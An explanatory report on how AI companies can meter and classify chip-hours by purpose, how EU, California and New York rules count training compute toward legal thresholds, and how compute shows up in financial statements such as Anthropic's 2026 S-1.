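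However, the 400,000 is a guess about rollouts that nobody generated, and company staff would have to make it. They might prefer a high estimate, since moving compute from serving to research makes the product look more profitable. They would also have to correct old accounts whenever the company trained on old conversations.

Charging the added work to training is the best rule for the main accounts because it relies on measured hours. A note should give the tokens and chip-hours of the customer answers that the company reused, so that readers can divide them between inference and training if they prefer. The rule also covers a company that changes its service to collect training data. If it generates four answers to a question, shows the customer one and trains on all four, the three that the customer didn't see belong under post-training.

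## Metering jobs, assigning idle capacity and closing a month's accounts

An organization can sort compute by purpose only if it knows what each job was for, and people forget that within weeks. It should therefore record each job's purpose at the start, measure chip-hours during the run, and check at the end of the month that the hours add up to the capacity it paid for.

### Labels at launch

On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler queues submitted jobs and assigns chips to them. It already records who submitted each job, how many chips the job held, when it started and ended, and whether it finished. Someone has to add three labels: the team that owns the job, its purpose (one of the eight categories) and the model it trains or runs.

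*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller record. A research job's record includes its code and datasets, a link to the agent that started it, and links to any jobs or agents it started. An inference record includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. That last field would identify customer traffic that the company later trains on.

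Existing software can record such labels. Slurm, a common scheduler, has a reporting tool, *sreport*, that can total usage by account and by "workload characterization key". An organization could use the account to record each job's owner and the key to record its purpose, and have the scheduler reject jobs that lack either.

The purpose label shouldn't affect how soon a job runs. In October 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* that when its researchers chose their own priority levels, every scheduled job was eventually marked "high". If evaluation jobs skipped the queue, researchers would soon label many experiments as evaluation.

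Jobs can be sorted after they run, but some will be left unclassified. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 GPUs in total. The researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names, and put the rest under "Other". In the newer cluster, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but only 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time.

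This lopsided distribution makes job labels easier to check. The newer cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, so roughly 640 of them were pretraining jobs, or 107 a month. One person could check all of those labels by hand and cover 94% of the GPU time. The older cluster would take more work because it had about 6,000 pretraining jobs, and checking them would cover only 69.5% of its GPU time. On both clusters, it makes sense to check the largest jobs first.

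Larger companies' published breakdowns mostly sort compute by operation. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 Alibaba departments. Based on job types that users supplied, it reports that the workload was 54.6% online inference, 21.6% offline inference, 19.5% training, 3.4% interactive development and 1.0% other jobs. Offline inference includes model evaluation and data generation, so the breakdown doesn't show how much inference went into improving models. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), by Google engineers, similarly divides work into training, real-time serving and bulk inference. These types help decide what hardware a job needs, but each job also needs a label for its purpose.

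### Collecting chip-hours from the scheduler

Published methods for shared clusters charge a job for every chip it holds, busy or not. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, calls this measure GPU-occupied time. OpenCost, an open specification for dividing the cost of a shared cluster, charges each job for the larger of what it requested and what it used, so a job that reserves eight chips and uses three is charged for eight.

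The ledger has to include jobs that never finished. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, about 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources. A ledger of only completed jobs would have missed at least 70% of the compute.

A long run can also produce many job records, because each restart may create a new one. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a training run on about 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Only a run identifier that stays the same across restarts can link these records. The paper recommends software that similarly tracks the whole training session, so that engineers can resume a run from its last checkpoint.

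The time between a failure and the restart can also add up. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* lists 54 failures of the links between GPUs, in jobs that used 800 GPUs on average. The average time to restart was 96 minutes, although the median was 0.2 minutes. A job that held 800 GPUs idle for 96 minutes would use 1,280 chip-hours. Under the rule for idle capacity, those hours count as part of the run unless it gives up the chips.

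### Metering a shared inference server

The scheduler records an inference server as one job that runs for weeks. That server may handle requests from customers, staff agents and a data-generation program at the same time, so dividing its hours among them requires a second meter.

One method counts tokens. The count needs weights, because generating a token takes more chip time than reading one. Suppose a group of servers uses 10,000 chip-hours in a day, and tests show that an output token takes ten times as much chip time as an input token:

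| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Share by plain count | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6 billion | 1 billion | 70% | 57% |
| Internal agents | 2 billion | 1 billion | 30% | 43% |

An unweighted token count would move about 1,300 chip-hours from internal use to serving. Engineers can measure the weights by running the server on each kind of token, but they need new weights for each model and type of chip. Cached input needs its own weight, close to zero.

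The other method divides each second of server time among the requests in progress. It needs no weights, and it charges more for requests that take longer. However, it charges a lone request for the whole server. Agents running overnight would then be charged for capacity that the company keeps for the morning's customers.

Weighted tokens are the better basis for the main accounts, provided the company also reports how long the servers stood empty. Otherwise the weights spread the empty time over all users. That time can be substantial. In Li and colleagues' data, the processing units of the GPUs used for online inference were active only 6% of the time at the median. Most of those jobs ran recommendation models, and the median for Alibaba's Qwen language models was 26%. These figures overstate the spare capacity because a chip that is generating text often waits for its own memory.

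*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) calls chips "execution-idle" when a job holds them but does no useful work with them. A scheduler counts these chips as in use, so they don't appear on the idle line of the accounts. *SAKURAONE* suggests that they distort the totals for some categories more than others. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers, mainly continued pretraining, spent only 1.1% of their GPU time below 20% utilization, while small jobs spent most of their GPU time below that level.

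### Matching the total to the capacity paid for

The total should come from a source independent of the scheduler, either the supplier's invoice for rented chips or, for owned chips, the number installed multiplied by the hours in the month. Version 1.2 of FOCUS, a common format for cloud bills, has a column that links each row of usage to an invoice. Computer Weekly's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) 1.2* describes this as a way to streamline the month-end close.

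An organization with several types of chip must first convert their hours to one unit. Dean and Larsen suggest "H100-equivalents" and want companies to publish the conversion ratios, since a different ratio can change every share in the ledger.

OpenCost divides the cost of a cluster into workloads, idle capacity and overheads such as management fees. Overheads use no chip time, so in chip-hours the check is simply:

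capacity paid for = hours held by jobs + idle hours + unexplained remainder

Consider a hypothetical company that pays for 100 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, which is about 139,000 chips running all the time. Its first attempt at a reconciliation might look like this:

| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs with complete labels | 84 |
| Jobs with no purpose label | 4.5 |
| Use that the scheduler did not record | 1.5 |
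| Chips that were broken, under maintenance or unassigned | 9 |
| New racks on the invoice but not yet in the scheduler | 1 |
| Capacity paid for | 100 |

The company knows that 10 million hours were idle but still has to find out what the 6 million hours in the second and third rows were for. The owners of the largest unlabelled jobs can usually explain most of them. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) lists system programs and debugging sessions that run outside the quota software as likely sources of unrecorded use at Runway, a company that makes video models.

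This check also reveals missing clusters. The Shanghai clusters ran no serving jobs because the laboratory serves its models from a separate cluster. Alibaba's trace omits the pretraining of its largest models for a similar reason. The 94.0% for pretraining in Shanghai and the 19.5% for training at Alibaba are therefore poor estimates of each organization's overall share and a poor basis for comparing the two.

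An organization may rent out some of the capacity it pays for. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some companies have committed to more servers than they can use. Hours rented to another company should go on a separate line and be excluded from the total used to calculate shares, since the organization doesn't train or serve anything with them.

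### Why chips sit idle

Slurm's utilization report breaks down unused capacity by cause. "Down" covers broken machines, and "planned down" covers maintenance. "Planned" covers time when machines were free but the waiting jobs were too large or too long to start on them. "Idle" is whatever remains. In the manual's example of one hour on a small cluster, 4,920 processor-minutes were available, of which jobs used 770, 120 were down, 239 were planned and 3,791 were idle.

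A cluster can have a long queue and empty chips at once because of planned time. If a job needs 1,000 chips and only 900 are free, the scheduler may keep those 900 empty until another 100 become available. Free chips can also be on servers that don't meet a job's requirements. Li and colleagues found that 28% of Alibaba's idle GPUs were unusable for a request that needed eight GPUs and 128 ordinary processor cores on one server. A job uses no chips while it is queued, so its waiting time stays out of the ledger.

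Companies keep other chips idle on purpose, to handle peaks in demand. A service that ran its chips at full load would have no way to clear a backlog. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory, that the expected wait grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. At 90% load, the wait is roughly 10 times as long as it takes to answer a request. This rises to 20 times at 95% and 50 times at 98%. Large groups of chips can run closer to full load because random bursts are smaller relative to the group's size. For the same limit on waiting, Runway's engineers put the safe load at about 70% for four GPUs and above 95% for 400.

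Demand also follows the working day. Runway's demand can fall to less than half its peak, so the company lends serving chips to research overnight. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. Alibaba fills its reserves with cheaper jobs that it can interrupt, which raised the share of GPUs assigned to jobs from 68% to 93%.

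Runway keeps serving and research in separate clusters, and moving a machine between them takes 20 to 60 minutes. Suppose 500 chips leave serving for ten hours a night, and the moves there and back take 40 minutes each. Of the 5,000 chip-hours, research uses about 4,330 and about 670 are idle. Charging the chips to serving because serving owns them would misclassify all 5,000 chip-hours.

The software that manages lending can easily cause borrowed GPUs to be charged to the team that reserved them. In an example from Kafonek and Dorsey, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using only 64, 24 and none. Other jobs borrow the remaining 64. The software records each borrowed GPU against the team that reserved it, so that the team can reclaim it. Copying those records into a ledger would charge the three teams for 152 GPUs when they used 88. The accounts need one field for the team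 that used the chip, which is charged for the hours in use, and another for the team that reserved it, which can be charged only for unused hours.

### A hypothetical month

After the investigation, the company's ledger for the month is as follows. The figures are invented.

| Category | Million chip-hours | Counted as improving the company's models |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, excluding rollouts | 12 | 12 |
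| Research experiments | 22 | 22 |
| Rollouts | 8 | 8 |
| Synthetic data | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 3 |
| Serving | 30 | 0 |
| Internal use | 9 | 6 |
| Idle | 10 | Depends on the rule |
| Total | 100 | 57 before idle time |

The ledger's figure of 57 includes all the evaluation hours, on the assumption that they all guided development. If 1 million of those hours were release tests, the figure would be 56. Of the 9 million hours of internal use, 6 million went to AI research and 3 million to office work and product engineering.

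The same month can now produce five different headlines:

| What the company reports | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs alone | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Jobs that update weights | (12 + 22) / 100 | 34% |
| Self-improvement share, idle time charged to serving | 57 / 100 | 57% |
| Self-improvement share, idle time divided in proportion to use | 57 / 90 | 63% |
| Self-improvement share, idle time charged to research | (57 + 10) / 100 | 67% |

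The 12% would rise to 20% if all the rollouts belonged to released models and the company counted them in its final runs. The 34% includes every experiment as training, so it is slightly too high if some experiments only ran models. The biggest gap, between 34% and 57%, comes from inference that the company used to improve its own models. The rule for assigning idle time changes the result by up to ten percentage points.

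### Three ways to treat idle time

**Charging idle hours to the team that reserved them** ties their cost to the decision to hold the chips. Chips held for the morning peak are a serving cost, and chips held for a large training run are a research cost. If serving had reserved 7 million of the idle hours and research 3 million, the self-improvement share would be 60%. The table shows the two extremes, 57% if serving reserved all the idle hours and 67% if research did.

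The drawback is that teams can make idle chips look busy. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) held on to GPUs by running placeholder jobs that did nothing, because they couldn't otherwise get chips quickly enough for debugging. Ai2 also retells a story from a 2011 paper in which a search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilization, so users added infinite loops to their programs. Charging for idle time creates a similar temptation, and it also misses hours that no team reserved, such as those on new racks.

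Dividing idle time in proportion to use is simpler and accounts for every hour. It gives the same shares as leaving idle time out of the total. Research used 57 million of the 90 million hours in use, so it receives 63% of the idle hours and its share of the total is also 63%. This makes the share hard to manipulate through reservations, but the share also doesn't show waste, because it would stay at 63% if idle time doubled while the work stayed the same.

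Idle capacity has to be divided in proportion to the chip-hours each category used. OpenCost also allows an even split among users, and Slurm divides a reservation's idle time evenly among the accounts with access to it. An even split among the seven categories in use would give a self-improvement share of 65%. Merging the first five into one category called "model development" would reduce that share to 63% without any change in how the chips were used.

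An organization that reports idle capacity separately doesn't have to choose a rule for dividing it among uses. Readers see 57% for improving the company's models, 33% for other uses and 10% idle, and can assign the idle share themselves. OpenCost's software can show idle capacity this way or spread it across workloads. Dean and Larsen also list it separately, at 7% in their example.

Idle time is best reported on a separate line in published accounts. A note should show how much of it each team reserved and how much had other causes, because a growing reserve for customers means something different from a growing number of broken machines. Managers can still charge teams internally for their reservations. If the company publishes a divided figure, the rules for cloud bills are a good model. The FinOps Foundation, which maintains FOCUS, wants the parts of a split charge to add up to the original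 charge and the method to be documented.

### Common bookkeeping errors

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | A team's labelled hours fall while its total hours stay the same | Reject unlabelled jobs and ask the owners of the largest ones |
| A large "other" line | "Other" is bigger than the changes that readers want to detect | List its largest jobs and add a category if many are alike |
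| A rule changed between periods | A share jumps on one date without a matching change in the jobs | Recalculate the earlier period |
| A shared base model counted twice | The totals for individual models exceed the total for final runs | Count the base once and name the models that use it |
| Overlapping records | Jobs appear to use more hours than the chips could supply | Remove the overlap before calculating shares |

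Missing labels usually skew the reported split, because some kinds of work are labelled less reliably than others. Suppose 5 million of the 6 million unexplained hours in the first reconciliation were experiments and 1 million were serving. If the company had published before investigating, it would have reported that 52% of its compute went to improving its models, instead of 57%.

The larger the "other" category, the less the accounts can show. If "other" is 8%, a three-point rise in research could come entirely from better labelling. Alibaba's "other" category was 1.0%.

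The monthly ledger counts the hours that trained a shared base model once. As with Olmo 3, adding up the totals for individual models counts those hours more than once. If two models share the base, the sum of their totals exceeds the ledger's figure for final runs by the hours that trained the base.

The scheduler can also cause overlaps. Under some settings, Slurm counts a chip as both allocated and down if engineers withdraw it while a job is still running on it. When the combined hours exceed the cluster's total, Slurm reduces the down time it records and writes a warning to its log. Those warnings are worth reading before the accounts close.

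### Restating earlier months

Whenever a company changes a rule, it should put the new rule in writing and recalculate at least one earlier period under it. Suppose the hypothetical company charges idle time to serving in March, then switches in April to dividing it proportionally. In April it uses 60 million hours to improve its models and 30 million for everything else, and leaves 10 million idle.

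| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 57% | 60% |
| New rule | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Publishing the March figure under the old rule and the April figure under the new one would show a rise of almost ten points, whereas using either rule for both months gives a rise of only about three.

The company can restate March only if it has kept the job records, not just monthly totals. Reports run later from a live database can differ from the originals. When someone renames or moves an account in Slurm, past usage stays with the old account, so a later report on the new one omits it. Recalculating stored totals after a change in default settings can also give different results. At each close, the organization should save a copy of the job records, labels, token weights and chip-conversion ratios.

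Publishing the method is as important as publishing the figures. Version 1.3 of FOCUS added columns that show customers how a supplier divided shared costs, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency*. Dean and Larsen suggest that AI companies publish their compute split every two weeks, with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Two weeks leaves little time to trace unlabelled jobs or to learn whether a candidate model will be released. Companies that publish this often should mark their first figures as provisional and publish corrections as separate entries, so that readers can tell whether a figure changed because a job was labelled late or because a rule changed.

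## What legal thresholds and proposed standards count as training compute

Some legal duties begin when the compute used to train a model passes a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. In addition to a monthly ledger, developers therefore need a running total for each model and a rule for what counts toward it.

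*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators chose training compute because developers can quantify it and know it in advance, and outsiders can verify it. Exactly what developers counted made little difference at first, because pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, so a model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on what its developer includes.

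### The European Commission's counting rules

The most detailed official rules on what counts as training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

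The annex defines training compute in two ways. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and for that purpose only compute that directly contributes to weight updates counts. The 10^25 threshold uses cumulative training compute, which is broader. As a general rule, it includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex gives these examples:

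| Work | Counts toward 10^25? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Includes all compute that directly contributes to weight updates |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | The earlier training joins the new model's total |
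| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluation | No | Applies to purely diagnostic work |
| Research experiments | No | Applies if they help the model only through what people learn |
| Training a distillation teacher or a reward model | No | Applies even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model |
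| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | |

The line between discarded data and failed experiments will be hard to enforce. Samples that a filter rejects count toward training compute, but a failed experiment in generating data doesn't if the developer throws the results away, so a developer that rejects a whole batch could describe it either way. Evaluation is also less clear than it appears in the table, because tests used to choose a better checkpoint are not purely diagnostic.

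The annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they should count under the general rule because reinforcement learning can't improve a model without them. Running a reward model to score rollouts should count for the same reason, although training the reward model is exempt.

Distillation is treated much more leniently than reusing weights. If a developer starts a new model from the weights of an old one that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the new model is over the threshold before its own training begins. If the developer instead trains the new model on the old one's outputs, the only part of the old model's compute that counts is what was used to generate those outputs.

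The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run starts, because they plan and reserve the chips in advance. A developer whose estimate passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, including after release. Everything the developer later builds from the same pretraining run counts as part of the same model. On that reading, the two larger Olmo 3 models are one model, because they share a base.

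### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines describe a hardware-based method, which converts chip time into FLOP using the chips' peak rate and utilization, and an architecture-based method, which counts operations from the model's design. For some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the architecture-based method reduces to the 6N rule, where N is the total number of parameters. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

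That formula can give very inaccurate results for other designs. Counting only DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hardware method gives the same result at 35% utilization. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they should document their assumptions. A poor guess about utilization can by itself cause an error larger than that. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 H100-hours of training at an assumed 50% utilization comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilization, the figure would be about 40% lower. Developers can avoid this error by measuring utilization.

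### Modified models and changes in 2026

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The documentation duties cover only the modification. But if the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the extra safety duties apply.

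In July 2025 the European Commission thought that few modifications would use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. Reinforcement learning makes that threshold easier to reach. A company that post-trained another developer's model as heavily as Cursor post-trained Composer 1.5 would probably exceed it comfortably.

The counting rules appear to be unchanged in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on some image-generation apps among that year's amendments to the Act, but no change to the compute thresholds. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but describes the same 10^23 criterion as the July 2025 text.

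The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

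### California and New York

California's definition is much shorter. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, experiments or evaluation.

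Rollouts probably count as training compute, since they are part of reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate data before training is harder to classify. A regulator could argue that the training run depended on the data, and a developer could reply that a separate job produced it before the run began.

The law also treats modified models differently than the Commission does. It applies to a developer that has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model seems to fall outside it even without a one-third rule.

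New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further on distillation. The first version, signed in December 2025, explicitly covered models distilled from frontier models, according to the National Law Review. They were covered only if their own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, $5 million pays for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered models with a thirtieth of the compute required by the main threshold.

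Lawmakers dropped that clause from the final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced the original definition, which also required compute costs above $100 million, with California's. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and does not mention distillation. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027.

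California's definition may still change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by the same date, and every year after that, whether to update it. The department has to consider whether developers can apply the definition before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A rule that counted data generation would close a gap but would be harder for outsiders to check.

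### Proposals from industry and researchers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI companies, published its principles in *Measuring Training Compute* before the Commission published its own. Both hold that operations at every precision should count equally and that developers may estimate compute from either hardware or architecture. The Forum also leaves out calculations repeated to save memory, because they don't make the model more capable.

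The forum would also leave out discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is narrower than the Commission's 30%, which covers every source of error. If several variants of one foundation model pass a threshold, the forum would have the developer report only the best one in each period, such as six months, because assessing them all would be expensive and add little information.

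Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (February 2025) starts from the ways developers could game a threshold. Its seven principles are meant to prevent gaming, avoid discouraging safety work and let different companies and jurisdictions apply the same rules. The rules described earlier for discarded work, distillation teachers and free public resources follow from these principles. Avoiding discouraging safety work is also a good reason to exclude tests that only measure risk, since a developer shouldn't reach a threshold by testing more carefully.

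The main dispute is over work that doesn't directly contribute to the final weights. The forum's reason for ignoring discarded branches would also apply to rejected samples of synthetic data. The Commission counts those samples but, like the forum, excludes failed experiments. Casper and colleagues are right that failed experiments can be essential to a model's success. However, one experiment may inform several later models, which raises the same double-counting problem as a shared teacher model. The Commission's rule is easier to apply to a single model, but it leaves out most research.

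### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data and 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on it. The training alone is 20% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But data generation also counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

| | European Commission | California and New York | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
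|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Discarded branches left out | Count |
| Training a distillation teacher | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts, unless it is a free public resource |
| Total for the example | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 | At least 1.1 × 10^25 |

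If the developer had also trained the teacher, using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total under Casper and colleagues' approach would rise to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's total would stay the same.

Whether the model passes the threshold can also depend on how rejected samples and repeated calculations are treated. If only the samples that the developer kept counted, the model would pass 10^25 only if the filter had kept more than two-thirds of them. Some developers save memory by running the whole forward pass a second time, which raises training compute from 6N to 8N FLOP per token. Counting the extra pass would raise the 8 × 10^24 to about 1.07 × 10^25, enough to pass the threshold without any data generation.

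The developer could lower its European total to 8 × 10^24, without changing the model, by making the dataset public. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data and states no exception for data that the developer itself released. Casper and colleagues would close this gap by counting resources that the developer released shortly before the project.

The example model is far below the California and New York thresholds whether or not data generation counts as training compute. A model that used ten times as much compute, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for data generation, would pass 10^26 only if data generation counted, and neither law specifies whether it does.

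### What a total for one model leaves out

A company could train fifteen separate models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. Together they would use 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, more than California's threshold for a single model, but none would reach the lower European threshold.

Experiments are a larger gap. Development took most of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project, and the Commission's rules would exclude most of that compute. In the previous section's hypothetical ledger, experiments and evaluation took 25 million of the 57 million chip-hours that went into improving the company's models, so about 44% would normally not count toward any model's threshold.

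Models that stay inside a company may also fall outside the European rules. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission treats an internal model as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Still, if only research agents use a model, the company can argue that no current product depends on it.

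In California and New York, a model can count as a frontier model without being released. Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither state's law requires these summaries to include the amount of compute involved.

AI agents that do research make it harder to apply the Commission's exemption for experiments, which covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If an agent designs an experiment, reads the result and changes the training code, no human may have learned anything. Taken literally, the exemption would then not apply, and the experiment would count toward the model's total. This could affect a lot of compute if agents lead as much research as Anthropic estimates. The guidelines don't address this case, although the Commission says its list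 of exemptions may change as technology evolves.

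## Where compute appears in published financial statements

Financial statements cover the whole company, while legal thresholds apply to single models and so leave out most of a company's research. Independent auditors also check the annual statements. However, accountants group spending to show investors whether sales cover costs, and their line items don't match the categories in a compute ledger.

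### Sorting costs by function or by type

Most technology companies sort their operating costs by function, meaning the job that the spending did:

- cost of revenue covers delivering what customers bought;
- research and development covers creating new products, including researchers' pay;
- sales and marketing covers finding and keeping customers;
- general and administrative costs cover lawyers, accountants and other central staff.

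Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting cost of revenue. Investors use it to judge whether extra sales would make money, so a company has a reason to record compute on one of the other three lines instead of in cost of revenue.

Companies can instead sort costs by type, meaning by what they bought. All pay then goes on one line and all computing on another, regardless of who used it. This shows neither the purpose of a chip-hour nor the operation the chip performed. Sorting by function resembles classification by purpose, since rollouts count as research even though they are inference.

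Even companies that sort by function can put the same compute on different lines:

| Use of compute | Usual line | Where else it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing, for trials and promotions |
| Serving free users | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing, as a cost of attracting paying customers |
| Training, experiments and rollouts | Research and development | The balance sheet, where the rules allow it |
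| Researchers' use of models | Research and development | Cost of revenue, if nobody separates it from customer traffic |
| Use by lawyers and sales staff | General and administrative, or sales and marketing | Research and development, if the company charges all internal use there |
| Idle capacity | The line of the team that reserved it | All lines, in proportion to use |

The table includes the balance sheet because international accounting rules let a company treat some development costs as an asset and spread them over later years. US rules generally require companies to record research costs as expenses when they arise.

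Inference for free users is the hardest to classify. Free users get the same product from the same servers as paying customers, which is a good reason to include their inference in cost of revenue. But a free account also works like a free sample, which companies normally count as marketing. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026) reports that some startups, including Cursor, book part of their inference as marketing, which raises gross margin without changing the total loss. Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter that ended in January and later turned positive. At −23%, a company spends $123 on cost of revenue for every $100 of sales, so moving $25 of that to marketing would raise the margin to +2%.

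The hypothetical company with 100 million chip-hours in a month shows how far the margin can move. At $2 per chip-hour, its compute cost $200 million. Suppose its revenue was also $200 million, and that 20 million of its 30 million serving hours went to paying customers and the rest to free users. Serving had also reserved 7 million idle hours. With no other costs of revenue, the choices are:

| What the company puts in cost of revenue | Cost | Gross margin |
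|---|---|---|
| Paid serving | $40 million | 80% |
| Paid and free serving | $60 million | 70% |
| Paid and free serving, plus idle chips reserved for serving | $74 million | 63% |

Revenue divided by all compute is 1.0 in every row. If the company stopped its research and gave up the chips reserved for it, that ratio would rise to 2.5, but all three gross margins would stay the same.

### Anthropic's single line for compute

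Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before they first sell shares to the public, reports spending on chips and data centers as one expense, "compute and infrastructure". Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. The expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months.

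| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.731 billion | about $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.555 billion | about $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | 1.72 |
| Nine months | $33.242 billion | $18.808 billion | 1.77 |

The compute figures for the first two quarters follow from the half-year total and the published ratio of 2.08, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency" (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the last quarter of 2025, the ratio was below 0.7, meaning Anthropic spent considerably more on compute than it earned in revenue.

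Subtracting the compute line from revenue leaves 45% of revenue for the first half of 2026. This is not a gross margin, because the line includes compute for research and internal use as well as serving. Sacra also warns against treating it as one. PitchBook (2026) may have made this mistake before the filing became public, when it wrote that compute data implied a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. A company would have 44% left if all its compute, including research, took 56% of revenue.

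The third quarter shows how little the ratio reveals about serving. It fell from 2.08 to 1.72, and Anthropic attributed its lower operating margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) adds that this capacity cost much more than capacity under Anthropic's long-term contracts. If it cost twice as much, the same capacity would have cost $2.5 billion at long-term prices. The compute line would then have been about $7.4 billion, and the ratio would have risen to 2.30.

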